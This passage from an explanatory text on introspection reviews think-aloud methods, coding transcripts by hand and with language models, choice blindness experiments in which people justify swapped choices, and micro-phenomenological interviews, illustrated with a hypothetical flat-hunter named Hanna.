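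### Running a session and coding the transcript

Researchers ask people to say everything that goes through their minds as they work. *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, an article on using the method in cross-cultural psychology, adds that researchers tell participants not to interpret or analyse their thinking. People then practise on a different task. In a study of choosing flats, they might count the windows of their childhood home from memory, which lets them practise talking without suggesting what to look for in a flat.

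When someone falls silent, the researcher gives a neutral reminder, such as "keep talking", and otherwise doesn't intervene. Asking "why do you say that?" would lead the person to explain their thoughts instead of just voicing them. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, used the reminder "Please tell me what you are thinking" and needed it only about once in 50 problems. They advise researchers to rely on training beforehand and keep reminders to a minimum, because pressing people for a complete report can interfere with the task.

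Afterwards, coders divide the transcript into separate statements and sort these into categories. Two people should do this independently, so that the researchers can check how often they agree. Suppose Hanna had thought aloud at her kitchen table after both viewings, with the two listings in front of her:

| What Hanna says | Code | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Eleven hundred. This one's nine-fifty." | Thought | She voices figures as she reads them. |
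| "Bed there… no, the door hits it." | Thought | She puts an image into words. |
| "I always check the rent first, I'm sensible like that." | Explanation | She describes her habits and stops comparing the flats. |
| "Buses. God, Mill Street, awake at five every morning." | Thought | A memory of an old flat comes up. |
| "That sun in the kitchen." | Thought | She remembers the second viewing. |
| "Side street, so I could sleep with the window open." | Thought | She works out what the location would mean for her. |
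| "Okay. The small one." | Choice | She announces her decision. |
| "Because quiet matters more to me than space." | Explanation | She has already chosen, and now ranks two features. |

A coder who looked only for words like "so" and "because" would misclassify Hanna's remark about the window as an explanation. The remark contains a reason, but the reason occurred to her while she was choosing, and nobody had asked for one. A statement coded as an explanation can still be true. Hanna did start with the rents this time, though one session can't show whether she always does.

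The transcript shows that she thought about noise before she chose, so the quiet did not first occur to her as a reason when her friend asked. But she also thought about the sunshine, and the transcript does not show which of these thoughts, if either, changed her choice.

### Whether talking changes the task

If talking changes how people think, even an accurate transcript will misrepresent how they choose in silence. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. For thinking aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than those who worked in silence. All the procedures tended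 to lengthen tasks. Ericsson was testing his own theory, and the results match its predictions for both kinds of speaking.

Russo and colleagues had reached a less reassuring conclusion in 1989. Each of their 24 participants did four kinds of task, one silently, one while thinking aloud, and two with a report afterwards. In one task, they chose between two gambles and were told to pick the one with the higher average payoff. For example, a 54% chance of $4.30 is worth $2.32 on average, while a 32% chance of $6.90 is worth $2.21. The other tasks were adding three-digit numbers, solving anagrams and completing patterns of shapes. The table shows average times for correct answers.

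| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Seconds, silent | Seconds, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 20 points higher | 33.8 | 41.2 |
| Addition | 14 points lower | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| Anagrams | No significant change | 14.2 | 20.4 |
| Patterns of shapes | No significant change | 35.8 | 38.4 |

Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for the result on addition, because mental arithmetic already fills short-term memory. It gives no reason to expect the result on gambles, where the figures are easy to say aloud. Russo and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that people who knew someone was listening did the tedious multiplication when they would otherwise have taken a shortcut. They conclude that researchers can't yet rely on theory to show that talking is harmless, and should include a silent group in each study for comparison.

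Each accuracy figure comes from only six people, who solved 45 problems each, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The results are also compatible with the meta-analysis. Russo and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy either when they averaged over all four tasks, because the gain on gambles offset the loss on addition. The near-zero average across the meta-analysis's 94 studies could likewise result from real effects in opposite directions.

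Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, ran a much larger comparison using a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Of the 640 people who thought aloud, 96 were given the same problems as a group of 60 who were not asked to. The 96 solved 49% of these problems and the comparison group solved 53%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The think-aloud group took about seven seconds longer per problem, but the same problems were hard for both groups.

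Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a correct answer. Hanna's choice of flat has none, so talking could change which flat she prefers without making her any more or less accurate. The few studies closer to her situation have conflicting results. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research* describes an experiment in which a computer recorded what people looked up before making a judgement. Thinking aloud slowed them down, but it did not change how much they looked up, in what pattern, or how accurate they were. However, Russo and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Biehal and Chakravarti in which thinking aloud did change how people made choices. A researcher who wants to rely on Hanna's transcript should therefore check, as Russo and colleagues advise, whether flat-hunters who think aloud choose the same flats as those who don't.

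### Analysing one's reasons

The evidence that people think differently when they explain themselves is much more consistent, and some of it concerns preferences. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with experts' ratings than those who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

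Wilson and Schooler offer a different explanation for the effect of each procedure. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. Rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike.

Agreement with experts is a debatable standard, particularly for jam, because a student who likes a brand that experts dislike has not made a mistake. The studies are better evidence that analysing reasons changes preferences than that it makes them worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) later acknowledged that the new attitudes might be better informed and less impulsive. They expect attitudes to be most likely to change when people know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs about it conflict, or when a reason that contradicts their original attitude happens to be prominent. Someone renting a first flat in an unfamiliar city could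 easily meet all three conditions.

Explaining their choices helps people with puzzles but makes their choice of jam agree less with the experts'. In one of the puzzle experiments that Ericsson and Simon review, people had to move a stack of disks between pegs under fixed rules, and those who stated a reason for every move found shorter solutions. Thinking about reasons helps with a puzzle of this kind. What makes a jam good is harder to put into words, so people who have to explain their liking may rely on whatever they can describe. *Thoughts Beyond Words* describes a similar problem with memory, which psychologists call verbal overshadowing, in which people who had tried to describe a face were later worse at recognising it.

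Explaining can also change how much weight people give each attribute. Ericsson and Simon report an unpublished study by Baranowski in which psychologists made two rounds of clinical judgements. Some had to talk through the second round while an experimenter asked for explanations. Judgements in one round predicted those in the other less well for this group than for colleagues who worked normally, which suggests that the group had begun to weigh the information differently. An interviewer who asks Hanna for her reasons before she has chosen could affect her choice in the same way, and her explanation might then fit the choice only because it helped produce it.

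### What a transcript leaves out

Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a transcript is fairly reliable for what it contains, but not for what it omits. People tend to fall silent when a task becomes difficult. They also often don't voice a thought that leads directly to an action, a pattern also found in studies of chess grandmasters. The thought that settles a choice may therefore be especially likely to go unspoken.

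People may also hold some thoughts back. In *Opening the black box*, Garg, Shelat and colleagues (2025) asked students to let their minds wander, sometimes while speaking their thoughts aloud and sometimes in silence, and then answer questions about their thoughts. In the first of their two studies, with 111 students, only 3 of 21 qualities and 1 of 18 topics differed between talking and silence. This is good evidence that talking doesn't disrupt the general flow of thought. But the differences included how private the thoughts were and how much they concerned love and sex. Someone choosing a flat while wondering whether a relationship will last might talk about the number of bedrooms instead.

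Asking people straight after a task doesn't reliably fill the gaps. In a study by Russo and colleagues, participants who saw only their answer afterwards reported 6.7 thoughts per gamble, compared with 9.7 for those who had talked while choosing. Participants who saw an addition problem again reported more of the early steps than those who had talked while solving it, 5.2 against 3.6, but they may have been redoing the sum and reporting that.

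The number of times someone mentions a feature doesn't measure its weight either. Hanna might mention the rent six times because the sums are complicated, and the sunshine once because there is nothing to work out. A researcher could find out what mattered by varying one detail, such as the distance to a main road, between otherwise identical listings while people thought aloud. If choices shifted mainly among those who talked about noise, this would suggest that the transcripts included something that influenced the choice. If choices shifted just as much among people who never mentioned noise, the transcripts would have left out an influence.

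### Transcripts coded by language models

Researchers have rarely had enough transcripts for such comparisons, because coding them by hand is slow. In the study by Wurgaft and colleagues, two of the researchers each took more than eight hours on average to code 50 attempts at the number puzzle. At that pace, the full set of 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. A language model coded them all in under two hours for $74, turning each transcript into a diagram of the steps the person had tried. It agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other. The researchers used models from 2024 and 2025, and better ones are now available.

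Silence remained a problem even though a voice detector automatically checked every 20 seconds whether people were talking enough. About a fifth of the original recordings contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. Wurgaft and colleagues also report that 47% of the people who failed problems requiring division never tried to divide, and suggest that the idea had not occurred to them. That may be true of most of them, but others may have considered division without mentioning it, since the researchers acknowledge that reports can be incomplete. An arithmetic step is also easier to identify than a consideration in choosing a home, so human and machine coders might agree less on a transcript like Hanna's.

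In *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, Xie, Xiong and Robert Wilson (2025) used transcripts to predict choices between risky options. They collected 44,038 pairs of transcripts and choices. Language models that analysed the transcripts predicted the choices better than established psychological models and neural networks did, so the transcripts contained information that the options alone did not provide. But someone who is thinking aloud often reveals a preference before formally choosing, and predicting the choice from such a remark reveals little about how the person arrived at it.

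Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*. They had a language model write small programs that simulate how each of 72 people chose between gambles. It wrote one set of programs from the person's choices alone and another from both the choices and the transcripts. The researchers then scored the programs on ten further choices by the same person. During this test the programs received only the gambles as input, so they could not use a preference the person had announced. Programs written with the transcripts did better on average, and for 43 of the 72 people. What people said on some occasions therefore helped to predict what they chose on others, which is to be expected if the transcripts reflect a stable way of choosing.

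For 50 of the 72 people, the transcripts also led to a different type of program. Many programs written from choices alone compared the two options directly, while the programs that replaced them first calculated an overall value for each option. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues take this as evidence that transcripts can reveal how a person chooses when the choices fit several explanations equally well. However, a language model can write different programs from the same data, so some of the 50 changes might have occurred without the transcripts. The researchers also used the ten test choices to select the best program from many candidates, which probably makes both sets of programs look more accurate than they would be on new choices.

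## Choice blindness experiments, in which people defend choices they did not make

Researchers can rarely prove that the reason someone gives for a choice had nothing to do with it. Neither the 1977 experiments nor transcripts of people thinking aloud could provide such proof. In 2005 a group at Lund University in Sweden found a way to do so, using sleight of hand. They let people choose one thing, handed them another as if it were the one chosen, and asked for their reasons. If someone praised a feature that only the second thing had, that feature could not have led to the choice.

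Most people accepted the wrong item without comment. The researchers used the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that the option they are shown as their choice is not the one they chose.

### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, told 120 people that they were studying choice and facial attractiveness. Each person looked at 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. Participants knew that the experimenter would sometimes ask for their reasons, but not when. The experimenter asked about six pairs, and for three of these, always the 7th, 10th and 14th in the series, swapped the faces:

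1. The experimenter held up the two photographs, with a second card showing the opposite face hidden behind them.
2. The participant pointed to the face they preferred.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve.
4. The participant picked up the card, saw the face they had rejected, and explained why they had chosen it.

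The face was out of sight for about two seconds. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had unlimited time. The researchers also used two sets of faces, with average similarities of 5.7 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, counting any sign that something had gone wrong. This analysis left out two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. After the task, an interviewer asked increasingly direct questions and then revealed the trick. People who said they had noticed something like it could sort through the pictures and pick out the swapped ones. Total detections, both during and after the task, came to no more than 26% of swaps, even including people who also picked out pictures that had not been swapped. One person could account for several of these detections, since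 noticing one swap makes people watch for the next.

People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. Even with unlimited time and less similar faces, they noticed only about 27% of the swaps as they happened. Overall, the similarity of the faces made no detectable difference. Before revealing the swaps, the interviewer described a hypothetical experiment in which faces were swapped in this way. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed the swaps in such an experiment.

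### Reasons for the wrong face

The researchers expected people to explain swapped choices differently, perhaps with more hesitation or less detail. Three raters, who did not know which choices had been swapped, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices. The explanations also did not differ in length, tense or amount of laughter, or in how often people could give no reason. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those explanations.

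Some explanations were clearly based on the swapped-in face, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair. Others were clearly based on the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they chose her because she smiled. A remark like "she has a nice face" could refer to either. The researchers could sort explanations this way only after a swap. When people received the face they had chosen, a reason they remembered and one they made up on the spot would both fit the picture.

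In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) looked for subtler differences between two new sets of explanations, 228 for unswapped choices and 163 for swaps that people had not noticed. Half of the participants gave their reasons without encouragement to elaborate, using 20 words on average. The experimenter encouraged the other half to keep talking for up to a minute, and they averaged 97 words. The researchers counted pauses, hedges such as "I suppose", nouns, positive and negative adjectives, and pronouns that can help identify lies. They also compared the texts by meaning, using a statistical method based on which words tend to occur together.

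The researchers found two differences, both in the longer explanations. People used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%) when talking about a face they had really chosen. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005. The researchers made about 50 comparisons of word counts, so two or three would probably have looked significant by chance, and they acknowledge that neither result survives a correction for this.

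The same method found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so it is less likely that it was too weak to detect differences between explanations for faces people had chosen and faces they had not. The lack of differences is also less strange given that everybody was holding a photograph while they talked. Someone describing the face in front of them may well use the same kind of language whether or not they chose it.

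### Jam, tea and pensions

Unfamiliar faces might be a special case, so the Lund group tried the method on taste and smell. For *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a stand in a supermarket and told 180 shoppers they were checking the quality of its jam and tea. Each shopper compared two jams and two teas, and the researchers swapped either the jams or the teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. After the shopper's first taste, the experimenter closed the jar and secretly turned it over. When the shopper tasted their preferred jam again, they got the other one.

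Shoppers noticed 14% of the swaps straight away. The researchers also counted people who said at the end that they had noticed, and people who merely found the second sample stronger, weaker or sweeter than the first. This raised the detection rate to 33% for jam and 32% for tea. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between a tea that smelled of mango and one that smelled of Pernod, an aniseed drink, people noticed fewer than half of the swaps.

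The shoppers may not have been able to tell the samples apart. They rated the ease of telling them apart at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea, and these ratings were no lower after an unnoticed swap. But the ratings are themselves introspective reports, which can be wrong. Asking shoppers whether two unlabelled spoonfuls were the same would have been a better test.

The researchers also told half of the shoppers that they could take their chosen product home, expecting this to make them more attentive. The offer made no difference to detection for jam, but for tea it lowered detection from 46% to 20%. Hall and colleagues suspect that some shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed the switch when they had not. They think this is more likely than shoppers with a gift being reluctant to complain.

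Choosing a pension is more complicated and involves written information. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, asked people in Dublin to divide imaginary pension savings among three to six funds in up to five rounds, using brochures modelled on real ones. In the second and fourth rounds, the experimenters replaced one of the chosen funds before showing the portfolio on a screen, first with a fund of similar risk and later with one that was much safer or riskier. Of the 98 people in the analysis, 24.5% noticed the similar replacement. Their sessions ended there, so only the others saw the dissimilar replacement, and 33.8% of them noticed it. Overall, people noticed 28.5% of the replacements, or 37.2% assuming that everyone who noticed the first would also have noticed the second.

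Raters then sorted the 115 explanations that people gave for swaps they hadn't noticed:

| What the explanation described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The fund the person had originally chosen | 71 | 62% |
| Features that contradicted the original choice | 23 | 20% |
| Nothing specific, or no reason at all | 21 | 18% |

One person who had chosen a low-risk fund of American and European bonds justified a fund called "Asia-100 Tiger" by saying that Asia was booming. Far more often, people saw the name of the new fund but gave their reasons for choosing the old one. One said that a biotechnology fund was attractive because it held European government bonds. These people had overlooked the change on the screen but still had some memory of what they had wanted. The exact share of each kind of explanation is uncertain, because the raters agreed on only 71% of the explanations and were told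 to be cautious about calling any of them a confabulation.

### Moral and political answers

Choice blindness also occurs with moral opinions, which people may hold more firmly than a preference for one jam over another. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey on general moral principles and issues then in the news. They used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's answers, then discussed the answers with them. People missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. They often argued coherently and unequivocally for the opposite of the position they had taken moments earlier.

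People who gave these arguments may already have had an opinion, since a thoughtful person can see a case for both sides of many moral questions. Someone who accepts the reversed answer as their own may give the case for that side, as Hanna could have praised the larger flat if her friend had misheard which one she took. But Hanna would have known that she hadn't taken the larger flat, while many people in this study apparently did not realize that the reversed answer wasn't theirs.

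The share of altered answers that people catch varies widely. *Depolarizing American voters* found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible. Participants corrected 12% of the changes in its first experiment, which used a magic trick on paper, and 41% in its second, which used a computer. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to believe that ink on paper has changed but are used to computers going wrong. However, the experiments also differed in their instructions, the number of changes, and whether people explained themselves in speech or writing.

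In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people corrected 61% of 161 altered questionnaire answers. The changes averaged more than half the length of the scale, yet 72% of people missed at least one of the three changes to their answers. Only 8 of the 54 participants suspected the researchers of anything. Those who corrected an answer without becoming suspicious thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. They could tell that the answer was not what they thought, even though they did not realise that somebody had altered it. Counting only accusations of trickery would miss this self-knowledge.

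### Changes that outlast the swap

Accepting the wrong option can also affect what a person prefers later. *Choice Blindness*, an overview by the Lund group, describes experiments in which people who were given the face they had rejected came to prefer it when they chose again. It reports a similar change for monetary gambles. It also reports that false feedback strongly influenced people's voting intentions a week before the 2010 Swedish election.

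One explanation is that people treat the altered answer as evidence about themselves, much as Bem's self-perception theory would predict. Someone who sees "agree" marked on their own survey can conclude either that they agree or that they made a bad mistake. If they trust themselves to fill in a form correctly, the first may seem more likely.

In a 2018 study of political attitudes, Strandberg and colleagues asked people about the same issues again a week later, and their answers were still shifted towards the altered ones. The shift was larger among people who had given arguments for the altered answers than among those who had only confirmed them. Making up reasons for a view may therefore help lead people to adopt it.

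The people who accept a swap are not a random sample. Many of them probably had weak preferences and might have changed their minds anyway. To measure the effect of the swap, researchers need to know how often people with equally weak preferences change their minds without a swap.

If a change of this kind lasts, it also makes later behaviour harder to use as a benchmark. Suppose a summary of Hanna's interview wrongly says that space matters most to her, and she accepts it. If she then chooses a large flat, the summary will look accurate, although it may have influenced her choice.

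### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

All of these results depend on people speaking up when they notice something wrong. The Lund researchers thought it unlikely that people noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Participants often seemed astonished when they heard about the trick, and shoppers in the supermarket study had little reason to deny noticing it once the researchers had explained it.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested more strictly whether people notice when their choice is swapped. At the University of Tübingen, 41 people chose between colour photographs and 23 others chose between faces. In eight of 30 rounds, the computer then showed them the picture they had not chosen. In each round, participants looked at the picture for five seconds while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised, and then explained their choice. At the end,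 the researchers told participants that some pictures had been swapped, showed them all the pairs and asked which ones had involved a swap.

| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps people mentioned at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps people identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Swaps people mentioned, identified or both | 92% | 72% |

With photographs, people later identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and they rarely mistook an unswapped pair for a swapped one. Ten of the 41 participants said nothing about the swaps while explaining their choices. Nine of these ten said afterwards they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons to fit those pictures. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", then explained the choice anyway.

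People who knowingly play along are not confabulating, since confabulation has to be sincere. Their explanations therefore tell us little about introspection, however convincing they sound.

The Tübingen researchers say they have conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without saying so, but some of that evidence is weaker, because people can work out later that a swap must have happened. If they prefer the photograph on the left but remember having to explain the one on the right, they may correctly mark the pair as swapped even if they noticed nothing at the time. Knowing about the trick may also make people too ready to say they saw through it. Participants who spoke up during the task, or described the wrong pictures before the researchers revealed anything, provide better evidence.

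The pupil measurements can also be interpreted in different ways. On average, people's pupils widened more after a swap than after an unswapped choice, whether or not they mentioned the swap. In the experiment with faces, this was true even of swaps that people neither mentioned nor identified later. These people may have noticed and forgotten, or the pupil may react to a mismatch that the person is unaware of. Pärnamets and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023 and attributed it to extra mental effort without awareness.

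It is also unclear how far the results apply to the card trick. People can easily believe that a computer made an error, and eight swaps gave each person many chances to become suspicious. At the first swap, only 10 of the 41 people who saw photographs (24%) said anything, which is close to the rates in older studies, but 31 of the 41 later identified that swap. The Lund researchers' interviews may therefore have missed some swaps that people noticed. But when the pictures were faces, people in the Tübingen study identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned, so people in the original experiment may still have failed to notice many of the swaps.

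### Trust in the experimenter

People might also keep quiet because they trust the person in charge more than their own memory. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* by making the experimenters look competent or incompetent. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and then clicked on a reason from a list that included "I chose the other card". Halfway through, two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error. An actor playing a researcher came to fix it, either confidently or while admitting that he didn't really know how.

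At the next swap, 44% of the students who met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who met the competent one and 13% of those who saw no error. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly. In a second experiment, an actor in the waiting room praised or criticized the laboratory. Five of the 20 students who heard the criticism reported the first swap, compared with none of the 21 who heard the praise. A third experiment, with 442 people online, used only a welcome message to suggest how experienced the researchers were. The message also affected reports of the first swap, but not of the later ones.

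Doubting the researchers could help people notice swaps, or it could make them more willing to report a suspicion they already had. In the second and third experiments, people who had reason to doubt the researchers also made more false reports, saying the computer had shown the wrong face when it had not. In the online experiment, the false report rate was 3.9% for these people and 2.4% for the others. This suggests that doubt at least partly made people more willing to speak up. Even so, most people with an incompetent experimenter still reported nothing, and earlier studies found no consistent link between missing swaps and a general tendency to comply or seek approval.

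The setting clearly matters, but no simple rule explains the differences between studies:

| Experiment | How researchers changed the option | Share of swaps people reported or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| *Depolarizing American voters*, first experiment | Trick with a paper survey | 12% |
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | Card trick | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues, jam and tea | Jar with two ends | 14% |
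| Marchant and colleagues, faces, no computer error | Computer | 18% |
| McLaughlin and Somerville, pensions | Computer | 25% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, second experiment | Computer | 41% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, photographs | Computer | 56% |

People reported few swaps when the trick was physical, but they reported almost as few in some computer experiments. The studies also differ in how long people looked, how often the swaps occurred and what counted as reporting one. In a Lund University doctoral thesis on choice blindness, Vogel writes that very little is known about its mechanisms.

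### Similar options, weak preferences and poor memory

If two options are nearly the same, a person may miss a swap without being wrong about anything important to them. Similarity had no detectable effect on how often people noticed swaps in the 2005 experiment, but it did in several others. Shoppers noticed more swaps between the least similar jams and teas than between the most similar ones. In the Tübingen experiment with faces, people mentioned fewer swaps when the two women were about equally attractive.

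The strength of a preference also matters. In both Tübingen experiments, people mentioned more of the swaps when they had been confident in their choice, and some of those who said nothing described the decision as a toss-up. Such a person may decide that the picture they received is just as good. They have then changed their mind, and their reasons may honestly describe what they like now. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes several other studies that fit this pattern. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps. People who had answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in exams, noticed almost all the changes to their answers. People were also more likely to notice changes to their political answers when they had strong views on the subject.

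Money did not have the same effect. The Tübingen researchers offered some participants a better chance in a raffle for correct answers, but these participants noticed no more swaps than the others. But all the participants were already highly motivated, and the raffle gave them no reason to care which photograph they got.

The evidence is mixed on whether people with better memory are more likely to notice a swap. McLaughlin and Somerville found no significant link between noticing a swap and remembering details of the task, but they measured memory with only five questions. In a field study reported in *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014), pedestrians identified someone in a line-up, and researchers later presented a different person as their choice. At the time, 68% did not report the change, and 40% still had not noticed it when questioned afterwards. People whose original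 identification was correct were more likely to notice. The Tübingen results also suggest that memory matters, since people remembered varied photographs much better than a series of unfamiliar faces.

These findings make it risky to apply the 13% figure to choices that people care about. Hanna would notice if the letting agent gave her the keys to the flat on the busy road, but she might not notice if a friend showed her the wrong one of two paint samples she had compared for a few seconds. What she attends to in meaningful choices falls between these cases. She may care about it a great deal, but a written description of it could be about as easy to alter without her noticing as a survey answer.

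### What the swapped choices imply about ordinary ones

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation of their 2005 results, in which confabulation is normal and anyone who thinks an explanation is truthful has to argue for it. The argument is that some explanations of swapped choices must be made up, because they mention features of the face the person did not choose. Raters can't distinguish explanations of swapped choices from explanations of ordinary ones, so people probably make up the ordinary explanations by the same process. In a commentary on the 2006 paper, the psychologists Moore and Haggard agreed that the similarity suggested this, but asked whether it was true of introspection generally.

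The argument is flawed because how an explanation sounds does not show where it came from. Suppose Hanna picks one of two photographs of kitchens because of its large window. A friend hands her the other photograph by mistake, and she says she liked the tiles. Next time she gets the right photograph and says she liked the window. The two answers may be equally long, detailed and confident, but only the second correctly explains her choice. Raters who compare only the wording cannot tell which one does.

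Even if Hanna composed both answers on the spot, the second could still be correct. She would be looking at the kitchen she chose, and what attracts her to it now may well be what attracted her a minute ago. Choice blindness experiments can't show how often this happens, because they lack an independent measure of why people made their original choices.

The experiments do support a narrower conclusion, that listeners should give little weight to how fluent, specific and confident a stated reason is. These qualities are good evidence of what moved someone only if people are less likely to produce a reason that has them when it is false, and after a swap at least some people produced false reasons that had all three. The covert noticing in Tübingen weakens this conclusion only slightly because, even if some of the speakers were insincere, their listeners couldn't tell.

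The experiments also show how much an explanation can depend on what a person is looking at. Everyone in the card experiment held a photograph, which after a swap was a misleading reminder of their choice. Many people seem to have relied on it, but some still mentioned the smile of a woman who was no longer in the picture. In most of the unnoticed pension swaps, people described the fund they had really chosen. So people can fail to notice a swap and still remember something of the original choice. They may also remember more with help. In a study that Marchant and colleagues cite, people detected 33% of swaps under the usual procedure and 80% when an interviewer guided them in recalling the moment they chose.

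## Interviews that return a person to a single moment of choosing

The people who caught 80% of the swaps had help from an interviewer, who took them back step by step to the moment of choosing. In *Neurophenomenology revisited*, Olivares, Vargas and colleagues (2015) trace this kind of interview to the French psychologist Pierre Vermersch. He developed it in the late 1970s to study how people solve problems, because success rates and reaction times didn't show what people were doing in their heads. Claire Petitmengin later adapted it for research on consciousness, and researchers now call it the micro-phenomenological interview. The interviewer asks how one specific past moment unfolded rather than why.

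Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, accept that people are usually unaware of how they choose, but argue that skilled questioning can make them aware of it. They distinguish the reasons for a choice from the steps that led to it. Someone getting dressed may know they picked their shoes for comfort, but not have noticed that they imagined how their feet would feel after an hour's walk.

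Ericsson and Simon's model of memory gives little reason to expect such an interview to work. If it takes eight to ten seconds to store a new combination of thoughts, a choice made in three seconds should leave few traces for an interviewer to find twenty minutes later. Petitmengin and colleagues hold that people store much of what they live through without meaning to or knowing it. Their example is the first thought a person had on waking that morning. Nobody tries to memorise it, but a person may recall it by imagining themselves back in the bed where they woke.

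### How the interviewer asks

If Hanna agreed to such an interview about her flat, it would go roughly like this:

1. The interviewer settles on one episode with a place and a time. Hanna won't be describing how she chooses homes, only the minute at her kitchen table when she decided.
2. The interviewer helps her recall what she could see, hear and feel there, until the scene is more present to her than the room she is sitting in. Interviewers look for signs that this has happened. People start to say "I" and use the present tense, speak more slowly, and look away into empty space.
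3. The interviewer asks what she did first and what happened then. Once the order is clear, they ask about single moments, such as whether she was looking at one room on the floor plan or at the whole sheet.
4. When Hanna drifts into opinions or justifications ("I've always needed quiet"), the interviewer brings her back to the table.
5. They go over the same minute several times, in finer detail each time.

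Throughout, the interviewer tries not to suggest an answer. "Did you take the small flat because it was quieter?" is a poor question because it gives Hanna a reason she can agree with without remembering anything. A better one is "When you knew it would be the small one, what had happened just before?" She might answer that she had pictured the bedroom window open, or the sun in the kitchen, or that she can't recall anything. Even this question assumes there was a moment when she knew, and some people decide gradually over several days.

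The signs in the second step suggest that a person is picturing something vividly, but people can vividly picture things that never happened.

### Face swaps with and without the interview

Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the Lund card trick with 30 management and engineering students, using photographs from the 2006 experiment. The students could take as long as they liked over each choice, and the experimenter swapped the faces up to three times, at the same points in the series as in Lund. In two of these swaps, the experimenter handed over the wrong face at once and asked the student to look at it carefully and say why they had chosen it. In the other, the student got the card face down and was interviewed before turning it over. The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, although the students had made the choices in about three seconds.

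The researchers varied which swap the interview followed, so the students couldn't prepare for it. If a student spotted a swap on seeing the card, the experiment ended. Otherwise the researchers questioned the student and revealed the trick at the end, as in Lund.

| When the student identified the swap | With the interview | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the card | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| At once, just before or after hearing about the trick | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
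| Later, with less certainty or after more prompting | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| Never | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |
| Total swaps | 25 | 48 |

The paper elsewhere gives the totals as 24 and 46, which makes little difference. More importantly, 12 of the 20 detections after an interview came only at the end of the session, so the 80% figure includes many people who turned over the wrong face without objecting. On seeing the card, 32% objected after an interview and 10% without one. If each swap counts as an independent test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in twenty tries.

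The experiment stopped once someone spotted a swap, so only students who had missed the earlier swaps reached the later ones. The fairest comparison is therefore the first swap, which all 30 students saw. Nine of them had the interview after that swap, and eight of the nine identified it at some point, compared with nine of the other 21. Three of the nine and three of the 21 objected when they saw the card. The interview seems to have helped, but the evidence comes from very few people.

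Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the interview helped by getting people to use a memory they already had. The students had not studied the faces harder when an interview followed, since they made those choices in 2.9 seconds on average and the others in 3.5. They also waited far longer to see the card again when they were interviewed, which should have made the swap harder to notice. Without the interview, students glanced between the experimenter and the photograph and described the face in front of them. The researchers suggest that the question "why" invited a justification, and that students had no reason to check it against their memory because they trusted the experimenter.

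In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, too, participants remembered their original choice fairly accurately, even though they hadn't noticed that someone had changed it. An interview that makes people consult such a memory could easily lead more of them to detect the change.

### Remembering the face and remembering the choice

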